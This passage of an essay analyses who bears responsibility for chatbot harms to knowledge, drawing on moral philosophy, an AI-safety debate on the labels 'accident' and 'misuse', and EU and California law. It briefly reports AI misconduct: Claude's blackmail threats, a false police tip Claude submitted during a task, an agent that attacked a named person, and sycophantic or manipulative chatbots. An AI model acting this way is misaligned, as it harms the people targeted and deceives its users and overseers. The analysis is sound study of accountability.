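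These reactions all concern responsibility, which can mean at least four things. A person may have caused a harm, deserve blame for it, owe compensation for it, or have a duty to prevent a repeat. If Anthropic's account of Claude's blackmail threats is right, people who wrote stories about evil AI helped to cause those threats, but nobody would blame them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, notes that under strict liability, property owners can be liable for damage their property does by accident, even if they are not at fault. An election office may have a duty to improve an unclear webpage that leads five chatbots to give the wrong deadline, whether or not anyone there was careless.

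### From a category to a culprit

People rarely spell out how they get from a category to a culprit. Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. The category names the main cause of the harm.
2. The main cause picks out an agent.
3. That agent is responsible for the harm.

With misuse, the main cause of harm is a bad use of the system, so the user is responsible. With an accident, the main cause is a fault in the system, so the engineer is responsible. With structural risk, the main cause is a set of incentives that no agent controls, so nobody in particular is responsible.

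This is close to the traditional rule for machines that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operator is responsible while the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. If no one is at fault for an accident, society shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The rule works for candles because nearly everyone agrees on what a candle should do. People don't agree in this way on how a chatbot should describe a strike. Unlike candles, chatbots also have deployers, who write part of the specification in a system prompt.

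The premise that a category names the main cause is partly circular. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a chapter on failures in large organisations, distinguishes one cause among many from the one people cite as "the cause". Which cause they cite often depends on what they expected of those involved. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, yet people can fairly cite the executive's failures as a major cause if the executive neglected a duty. Similarly, when a chatbot repeats a story from the Pravda network, an analyst who expects chatbot companies to check their sources will call it an accident, while one who thinks only the propagandists did wrong will call it misuse. Both analysts have judged who fell short before choosing the category, so the category is not independent evidence of blame.

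The main cause of a harm may also not identify the expected agent, or any agent. When the bookshop's chatbot pushes sponsored titles, the user is the customer, who is the victim. When a slant comes from thousands of example answers and the preferences of many raters, the cause is a training process to which each engineer contributed only a small part. Conversely, a slant shared by many companies' models looks like nobody's doing until someone traces it to a dataset that has a maintainer.

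Even when the category identifies the right agent, others may share responsibility. The consultant who commissioned the New Hampshire robocalls deserves blame for them, but whether the company that supplied the cloned voice should have checked whose voice it was is a separate question.

### The dispute over the word "accident"

In a January 2023 post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger objected to how people were using these labels. The post is about human extinction, but much of its argument also applies to smaller harms. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI negligently, without properly accounting for the harm to everyone else. Krueger argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who "should have known better", and that calling it misuse is also wrong because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In Krueger's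 view, most people are simply selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. His examples included a driver who shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA, and President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, a commenter, answered that people in road safety are dropping the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Coutu compared its use to the plea of a child who has broken a vase. Byrnes thought the vase example supported the opposite view, because a parent who says "you should have been more careful" accepts that it was an accident and still blames the child.

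Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on four areas of risk, thought that "structural" was more likely than "accident" to let companies escape blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Shah agreed with Krueger that "accident" sounds blameless when nobody is deploying a product. Krueger saw the rhetorical case against "structural" but worried that people who think of these risks as accidents may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

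Rob Bensinger defended the distinction between misuse and accident, which depends on whether the developers intended the bad result, as a very natural one. On this view, a would-be dictator who loses control of an AI has had an accident, because what someone wanted to do with an AI doesn't matter if they can't make it do that. Bensinger did complain that the word "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate. Another commenter proposed "recklessness" instead, but Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide the warning was not about them.

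Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the result or only that they could predict it. The answer matters for harms to knowledge because, if intending means seeking, a known slant that a company leaves in place goes into the same category as a fault that nobody had noticed. Krueger would keep the two apart, writing elsewhere in the thread that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

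The argument about the connotations of "accident" is harder to settle, because the commenters offered examples from radio, aviation and car insurance but no evidence of how most readers understand the word. Both sides may be right about different settings. In aviation, an accident usually leads to an investigation that can find fault, while in a company's apology the word may serve as an excuse. Krueger later said the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed that they make a poor pair for this purpose.

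### A scale of knowledge

Criminal law has long distinguished more than two states of mind and ranked them by culpability. A commenter under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing this ranking, and Krueger's post includes a slide on the same idea. The table applies the ranking to a developer whose chatbot describes strikes more favourably than its published guidelines call for.

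| Level | State of mind | The developer of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | Trains the model to favour strikers |
| Knowledge | Does not want the result but is practically certain of it | Confirms the slant and releases the next version anyway |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a serious risk and takes it without good reason | Reads a credible outside audit and releases without checking |
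| Negligence | Does not know of the risk but should | Never tests for political slant |
| Faultless accident | Could not reasonably have known | Tests carefully but misses a slant that appears only with rare wording |

A developer moves up this table as it learns more about the slant, so the scale covers known slants and separates a company that is sure of a slant from one that only suspects it. OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o probably falls between negligence and recklessness, since staff knew of the general danger but had only testers' impressions of that model.

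One deployer can also have two positions on the scale. A campaign that trains a chatbot to change voters' minds persuades with purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues have published evidence that such training tends to make a model's claims less accurate, so if the campaign knows this and checks nothing, it is reckless about the falsehoods. When a propagandist plants a story for chatbots to find, the propagandist acts with purpose, while the company whose chatbot repeats it may be negligent at first and reckless after a warning. The scale fits these cases because it applies to each person and each effect separately, whereas a category has to describe the whole harm.

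A high position on the scale matters for blame only if the result was wrong. A company that openly sells a pro-worker assistant slants it on purpose but may have done nothing wrong. The scale could also reward ignorance, because a company that never tests its model cannot be certain that the model is slanted. Thompson's answer is that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

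### Many hands

The scale was made to judge one person's state of mind, but a company's knowledge is spread over many people. One engineer may have measured the slant, another may have written the examples that caused it, and a manager who saw neither may have approved the release. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). It may be unfair to blame individuals who each did little, but blaming only the organisation treats its careful and careless members alike.

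Thompson thinks investigators can usually trace responsibility to individuals further than they try to. A common excuse is that if one person had not done it, someone else would have. If that excuses one person, it excuses everyone involved, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would have depended on it had nobody else been doing enough to produce the same result.

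Thompson's rule shows a limit of the one-agent test. Suppose five developers know that their chatbots give Arizona voters an outdated deadline. Each reasons that correcting it would achieve little, because voters would get the same wrong date from the other four chatbots. The one-agent test would class the overall misinformation as structural, but by Thompson's rule each developer is still a cause of it and can deserve blame. The test is useful for deciding where to intervene, but several agents may be to blame for a harm it classes as structural.

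Thompson also advises investigators to describe outcomes narrowly. Somebody may well be responsible for releasing a chatbot without testing it for slant, although nobody in particular is responsible for a decline in public trust. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen exactly that mistake, provided that mistakes of that kind were probable.

Even after all this, the damage may seem far out of proportion to the individuals' faults. Thompson's remedy is to give specific people the job of finding flaws in how the organisation works and correcting them or recommending corrections. A chatbot company could make one person responsible for measuring slant before each release, with the power to delay it. If a later model was badly slanted, that person would be answerable, even if hundreds of people had worked on the training. The person would need to be both independent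 and well informed, and Thompson admits these requirements conflict, because overseers learn a lot from friends inside the organisation.

### When one person makes no difference

Millions of people now ask a chatbot before thinking a question through, and nobody can appoint an overseer for them. Each can say that their choice makes no difference. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) treats this as a problem for consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. If an act changes nothing, a consequentialist seems unable to condemn it, even when many such acts together do great harm.

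Kagan's answer starts with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will be the trigger should expect to add 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken to the order, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken as it was sold. More generally, if one of *n* acts triggers a harm of size *B*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. That can easily outweigh a small benefit to the person who acts.

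This reasoning fails when people know they are nowhere near a trigger. In the example of 1,001 voters, one more person copying the model raises the chance of a wrong majority by about 0.17 percentage points if 167 people already copy it, but by almost nothing if 400 do. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses a similar objection about food, which is that slack in the supply chain may make a shopper's chance of affecting an order much smaller than the average suggests. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* also argues against relying on expected consequences in such cases.

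Other harms may have no trigger. Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each increasing the current by too little for the victim to feel. One more machine-written page may likewise affect the variety of the web by too little to notice. A programmer's unposted question is different. Somebody may later need exactly that answer, so posting the question has a small chance of making a real difference.

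The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) that an act can help without making a difference. Nefsky uses Derek Parfit's example of ten thousand people who each have a pint of water for ten thousand thirsty men in a desert. One pint poured into the shared cart gives each man about one extra drop, which seems too little to notice. Nefsky thinks the donor can still make progress towards relieving the men's thirst, as long as the outcome depends on what people do. If a machine is certain to fill the cart anyway, the donor no longer has that reason to give. In an earlier summary in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky similarly says that voters may see a vote as real progress towards a result without expecting it to decide the election.

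Nefsky doubts that symbolic reasons can solve the problem on their own. If the only point of donating water were to express concern, a person could hold up a banner instead and keep the water. Similarly, a programmer who praises open knowledge online but keeps every solution private expresses support without adding to the archive.

If Nefsky is right, people have a reason to preserve shared sources and independent judgement even when their own contribution is tiny. But having that reason is far from enough to make them blameworthy when they don't act on it. A programmer who saves an hour by asking a chatbot has at most passed up a chance to do a little good, and nobody would owe compensation for that.

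### Responsibility without blame

Young's account is for cases where many people contribute to an injustice and most of them have done nothing blameworthy. Young's example is the clothing trade, in which one American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who breaks labour law deserves blame and punishment, but a shopper who buys a shirt made there does not, and nobody could trace a particular worker's injury to a particular purchase. Young still thinks shoppers and retailers would be wrong to say they have nothing to do with the injustice.

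In Young's "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. Those with more power to change the process have more responsibility. Victims can share it too, as garment workers do when they organise. Young also asks people to question conditions they usually accept as normal. She wants the model to supplement ordinary blame, not replace it.

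Young's model would replace "nobody in particular" with a long list of people who have something to do about the decline of public question sites. Programmers could post the solutions that chatbots helped them find, and employers could give them time to do it. Chatbot developers, who have much more power than any one programmer, could make it easy to publish a useful answer where others can correct it. None of them would have to admit fault first, which matters because, as Young observes, people who feel accused tend to look for someone else to blame.

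Thompson would see a danger in a list this long, since "if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". Young acknowledges that the model doesn't yet settle how much each person should do. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) examines the more basic question of what it means to be connected to an injustice. It is unclear, for example, whether someone who only reads a machine-written page is connected to the loss of human-written ones. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model plays down culpability, in this case that of American voters for continuing the Iraq war.

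The model also applies only where there is an injustice. By this Young means processes that threaten large groups with domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while others gain power or wealth. The loss of independent judgement might qualify as an injustice if people became unable to challenge the few companies that supply their answers. It is much less clear that a programmer who gets a quick, correct answer has suffered anything comparable to sweatshop labour.

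### When a model surprises its makers

Matthias's main concern was machines that learn. People are responsible for what they can control, and control requires some ability to predict. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adjusting to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and missing an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, so no one can fairly be blamed. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap and thinks society must either accept it or give up such machines, which is unrealistic.

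Anthropic could have predicted that a model performing made-up tasks on live websites would sometimes submit something it shouldn't, even though nobody there could have predicted what Claude would write in its false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Thompson's standard, foreseeing the kind of mistake is enough, so the tip only looks like an example. Matthias himself describes errors as unavoidable in any system that learns by trial and error, and a company that knows errors will happen can prepare for them. Unlike the lift's manufacturer, developers can also usually test the same version of a model that the public will use.

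Some gap may remain for kinds of failure that no one had reason to imagine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. One reason to agree is that other kinds of responsibility can remain even when no one is to blame. A company could still compensate the victims of an unforeseeable error and take steps to prevent another. By 2023 Matthias emphasised power more than prediction, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

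The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite problem, in which too much blame falls on one person. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Like the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's cases, Three Mile Island, accounts of the accident focused on operators' mistakes even though the control room had given them misleading signals. The Uber crash is at least a partial example. Arizona prosecutors charged the car's operator and not the company, though the operator did bear some of the blame.

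For harms to knowledge, the nearest human is often a user who trusted an answer or a journalist who published it. How much blame they deserve depends on how easily they could have checked it. Ars Technica could easily have checked the quotations it attributed to Scott Shambaugh. But a person who sees a single answer from a chatbot has no practical way to discover that the chatbot treats two religions differently. Telling that person to check the chatbot's answers would shift blame to them without giving them a way to avoid the harm.

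### Who the public thinks should act

Members of the public do not seem to match blame to category very closely. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August and September 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a writer uses it to invent a fatal train accident. At the end of the survey, the researchers asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI and sorted the written answers.

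| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Regulators and government bodies | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

Participants could name more than one group, and 29.5% described the task as a joint effort. They named governments most often, although none of the three categories singles governments out. Many participants thought AI companies were the most responsible and best placed to act, because "they built it", but wanted governments to make sure the companies acted. Those who mentioned users mostly wanted them to check answers and avoid relying on chatbots too much.

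These figures concern who should act, not who deserves blame. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite suggest that the wording of the question matters. In one, people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users for harm done by algorithms. In another, Americans gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave companies. The new survey's participants were also unusual, since 93% used generative AI, and most scenarios asked them to imagine being the user. The researchers suspect that this made people less likely to think of users as a source of harm.

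Participants also knew much more about some causes than others. They often mentioned invented facts and poor answers, which are visible on the screen, but rarely mentioned how developers collect data or what they disclose about a model's limits. People who see only the final answer may therefore expect too much of users and too little of developers. Li and colleagues warn against giving users "responsibility without power", and want chatbots to include features that help people verify what they read.

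## Laws that assign duties without using the three categories

Governments already have rules for some of these harms, and none of the main ones depends on classifying a harm as misuse, accident or structural risk. They base a company's duties on its role, its product's effects or the risks it could have foreseen. Intention still matters under some of them, so a company that deliberately slants its chatbot's answers can have different duties from one whose chatbot picked up the same slant in training.

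### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. It has applied since February 2, 2025, as Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, reports. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
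2. The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. These techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

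The ban covers both deployers and providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name. A bookshop that builds a branded assistant on a rented model may be both. Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or bypass its safeguards. Providers must guard against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, as far as this is feasible and proportionate. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

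The fourth condition excludes most harms that consist only of people coming to believe something false. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and treats wider harm to society as something that may compound them. It considers how many people a system affects, but also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A chatbot that cost each of a million customers two euros would therefore probably fall outside the ban, even though the total loss would be two million euros.

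### Whether the ban covers unintended manipulation

Some legal scholars have read the ban as covering only intentional manipulation. Their best evidence is the word "purposefully". The Commission's original 2021 proposal also required an aim, because it banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Recital 29, which explains the ban in the final Act, still describes circumstances in which it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour, which suggests that intention matters. The Commission also says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

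The European Commission, by contrast, calls intent to distort behaviour "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition". It says a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly, without anyone intending it. In one of its examples, a company builds a wellbeing chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. If someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result, and the company has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies even though the company meant well.

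The text supports the Commission on the third condition. Lawmakers replaced "in order to" with "the objective, or the effect", so a company does not have to intend the distortion. The explanatory passage, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 29*, also refers to systems with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and it does not require anyone to intend the significant harm.

"Purposefully" is harder to dismiss, because it describes the technique in the second condition. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to flatter customers so that they will stay longer, and some of them make ruinous purchases as a result. The shop chose the technique on purpose, but the distorted purchases were only an effect. Both phrases would therefore still mean something if the ban required somebody to choose a manipulative technique. On this reading, the ban would not cover manipulation that a model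 learned in training without anyone choosing it.

The Commission avoids that result by including techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, and by allowing the aim to be the system's own. This is a strained but possible reading of "purposefully". The Commission's position is stronger on deception, since "purposefully" may apply only to "manipulative" and not to "deceptive". The text does not require a company to intend distortion or harm, but it leaves real doubt about whether it covers manipulative techniques that nobody chose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

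Even the Commission would not ban every accident. It exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm. A chatbot that makes up facts may also be exempt, particularly if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. In these cases, exemption depends on what the provider could have foreseen and what it did about it, a test close to negligence on the culpability scale.

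### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign must assess four risks in every such model: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

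The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of a model enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. The targets are large populations or powerful decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Unlike the ban in Article 5, this definition covers distorted beliefs even if they do not lead to a harmful decision.

Signatories must test a model for these risks before release, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. Most large Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching the underlying duties.

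Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments are an example of this kind of testing. The company used the same methods for the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues write that Article 5 and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They think developers should also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, because developers can observe these attempts before release. They add that harm too small to matter to one person may still be large for a society.

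The word "strategic" limits the code's definition. A popular chatbot that leans towards one party could distort the beliefs of a large population without anyone having a strategy. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a developer could assess such a lean as one of these risks. But the code leaves the developer considerable discretion over whether to do so.

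### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires providers of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year. Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025) reproduces the text, which covers risks from "the design or functioning of their service", from related systems and from "the use made of their services". A single assessment therefore has to include faults, deliberate abuse and ordinary use.

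The provider must look for "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on, among other things, civic discourse, elections, public health and fundamental rights, including media pluralism and consumer protection. Intentional manipulation of the service may be one factor in these risks. If a search service kept finding the Pravda network's articles, its provider would have to examine both the network's behaviour and its own method of choosing sources, but would not have to decide which was the real cause. Article 35 then requires the provider to reduce the risks it has found.

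The Commission designated ChatGPT under these rules on August 31, 2026, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The legal ground is that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that can search the web and therefore qualifies as a search engine (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 only the general rules for search engines apply to ChatGPT.

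It is unclear how far the designation covers conversations that involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election, where the designation should cover a request for the candidates' names but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Excluding such conversations would leave out many of the answers most likely to influence a voter.

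Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, who are only part of ChatGPT's audience there. Against this case, they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. Even if the argument fails, they expect the assessment of search to reveal something about the whole product, because a model's training affects how it selects and cites sources.

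The Commission could have tried to classify ChatGPT as a platform instead. Stan argues that this might have helped OpenAI, because platform law generally protects companies from liability for material their users upload. Applying that protection to a chatbot would imply that its answers were someone else's content.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a discount after flying. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) includes the case among its examples of harm from chatbot errors.

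California bars a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh led to a lawsuit in California, its operator could not argue in defense that the agent had acted alone.

AB 316 does not fully close the responsibility gap, because a defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. The law also creates no new right to sue, so the injured person still needs a ground such as negligence, fraud or defamation. Under AB 316, the lift manufacturer in Matthias's example could not blame the lift for the executive's missed meeting, but it could still defend a negligence claim by showing that the delay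 was unforeseeable.

### Defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 directive.

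An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not what the manufacturer knew or intended. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, since outsiders rarely know which stage of training produced an answer. Manufacturers keep some defences. One, available in most cases, is that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

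The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Without one of these kinds of damage, a person can't claim for a false belief or a financial loss, however defective the chatbot that caused it. For example, someone who falls ill after following a chatbot's medical advice may have a claim under the directive, but someone it persuades to buy an overpriced flight does not.

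Even the second claim is uncertain, because the directive excludes information as such from the definition of a product. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's advice, like the newspaper's, consists of words, but the software composes them to answer one person's question, so a court could reasonably treat dangerous advice as a software malfunction.

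### One shopping assistant under each rule

The bookshop's assistant, available in both Europe and California, could steer customers towards one publisher's novels without telling them. This could happen because the publisher pays for it and the shop writes the instruction, or because the model learned the preference from its training text without the shop or the developer knowing. Customers would see the same recommendations in both cases.

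| Rule | The shop ordered the slant | The slant emerged in training |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably manipulative, but legal under this ban unless significant harm is likely | Same harm condition, and doubtful whether the technique is "purposeful" |
| Code of practice | No duty for the shop; a developer that signed must assess large-scale manipulation | Same, but "strategic" fits less well |
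| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | No duty for a small shop; a designated service must assess the risk | Same |
| California's AB 316 | The shop cannot blame the AI | The shop cannot blame the AI but can argue that the slant was unforeseeable |
| Product Liability Directive | No compensable damage | No compensable damage |

None of the five rules gives much help to a customer with a mildly disappointing novel. The best European remedy for the paid slant is older EU consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices and, as the European Commission observes, has no threshold of significant harm. A practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's purchase, and even accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it in a distorting way. That describes the bookshop experiment, in which the chatbot mostly neglected the competing books instead of lying. Consumer law also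 bans search results that hide paid placement.

An assistant's unpaid preference for one publisher is harder to challenge, since there is no payment to disclose. A trader can still break consumer law by accident. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that a cable company's wrong answer to a single customer could count as misleading even if it was an honest mistake. But that answer concerned a date that anyone could check. A regulator would find it difficult to show that the assistant's preference was misleading, because there is no agreed best novel.

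Intention therefore affects the shop's legal position most under consumer law and, depending on how courts read "purposefully", under Article 5. It does not affect liability under the Product Liability Directive or the duty to assess risk under Article 34. Payment also matters for a designated service such as ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI, which had announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation, will have to publish a repository of its ads. The repository could include a paid recommendation but would not include a preference that the model had learned without payment.

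The result can change if the assistant sells something riskier than books. In one of the tests by Maier and colleagues, models promoted payday loans to a user in financial distress. Significant financial harm is much more likely in that case. A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), may also matter because it covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The European Commission gives the example of AI used to target people in poor areas with predatory financial products.

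In its comments on this second ban, the Commission also comes close to setting a rule for faults that a company knowingly leaves in place. It says that an unintended bias against poor people does not automatically count as exploitation. But it would treat a company as exploiting them if the company knew that its system unlawfully discriminated against them and that significant harm was reasonably likely, and took no corrective action. A lender's chatbot could therefore become illegal because of what the lender had learned, even if the chatbot's behaviour stayed the same. The bookshop's unpaid slant would not become illegal in this way, since neither unlawful discrimination nor significant harm is likely.

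### Harms that none of these rules covers

Several harms to knowledge fall outside all five rules. If thousands of programmers stop posting questions, or millions of people get similar ideas from similar models, there may be no manipulative technique, no defect and no injured person to bring a claim. AB 316 has no effect unless someone sues. The code of practice concerns strategic distortion, but people can stop thinking independently without anyone planning it.

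Individual victims are easier to protect. When ChatGPT generated a false story that a Norwegian user had murdered his children, European data protection law gave him grounds to complain because it requires personal data to be accurate. A false claim about a strike in 1919 may mislead far more people, but it may not violate the rights of anyone alive.

More accurate chatbots might not solve the problem either. Li, Yi and Chen argue that regulators have focused on factual accuracy and struggle with answers that reinforce a bias or make people's views more alike. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people may trust a more accurate system blindly and so check less. The example of voters copying an accurate model shows how this could happen.

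Article 34 comes closest to covering harms of this kind. It applies to risks that stem from a company's service, whether or not the company could have prevented the harm alone. A designated chatbot provider therefore could not leave its model's political lean out of its assessment just because competitors' models lean the same way. But each assessment must be specific to one provider's services, so nobody has to assess the combined effects of all providers' services. The decline of a programming forum is also hard to connect to civic discourse, elections or any of the other listed effects.

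There are good reasons not to fill this gap with a general ban on causing false beliefs. A law that made people liable for every false belief they spread would threaten newspapers, teachers and anyone who argued in good faith and turned out to be wrong. Regulators would also have to decide which beliefs were false, including in political disputes that have no neutral answer. A duty to study the effects of a large service carries less risk of these problems than liability for individual opinions.

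The Digital Services Act could help with such study because it lets approved researchers request data from designated services to investigate systemic risks. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT once its new duties apply in January 2027. To find out whether several chatbots were making people's opinions more alike, they would also need data from companies the Commission has not designated, and those companies could refuse.
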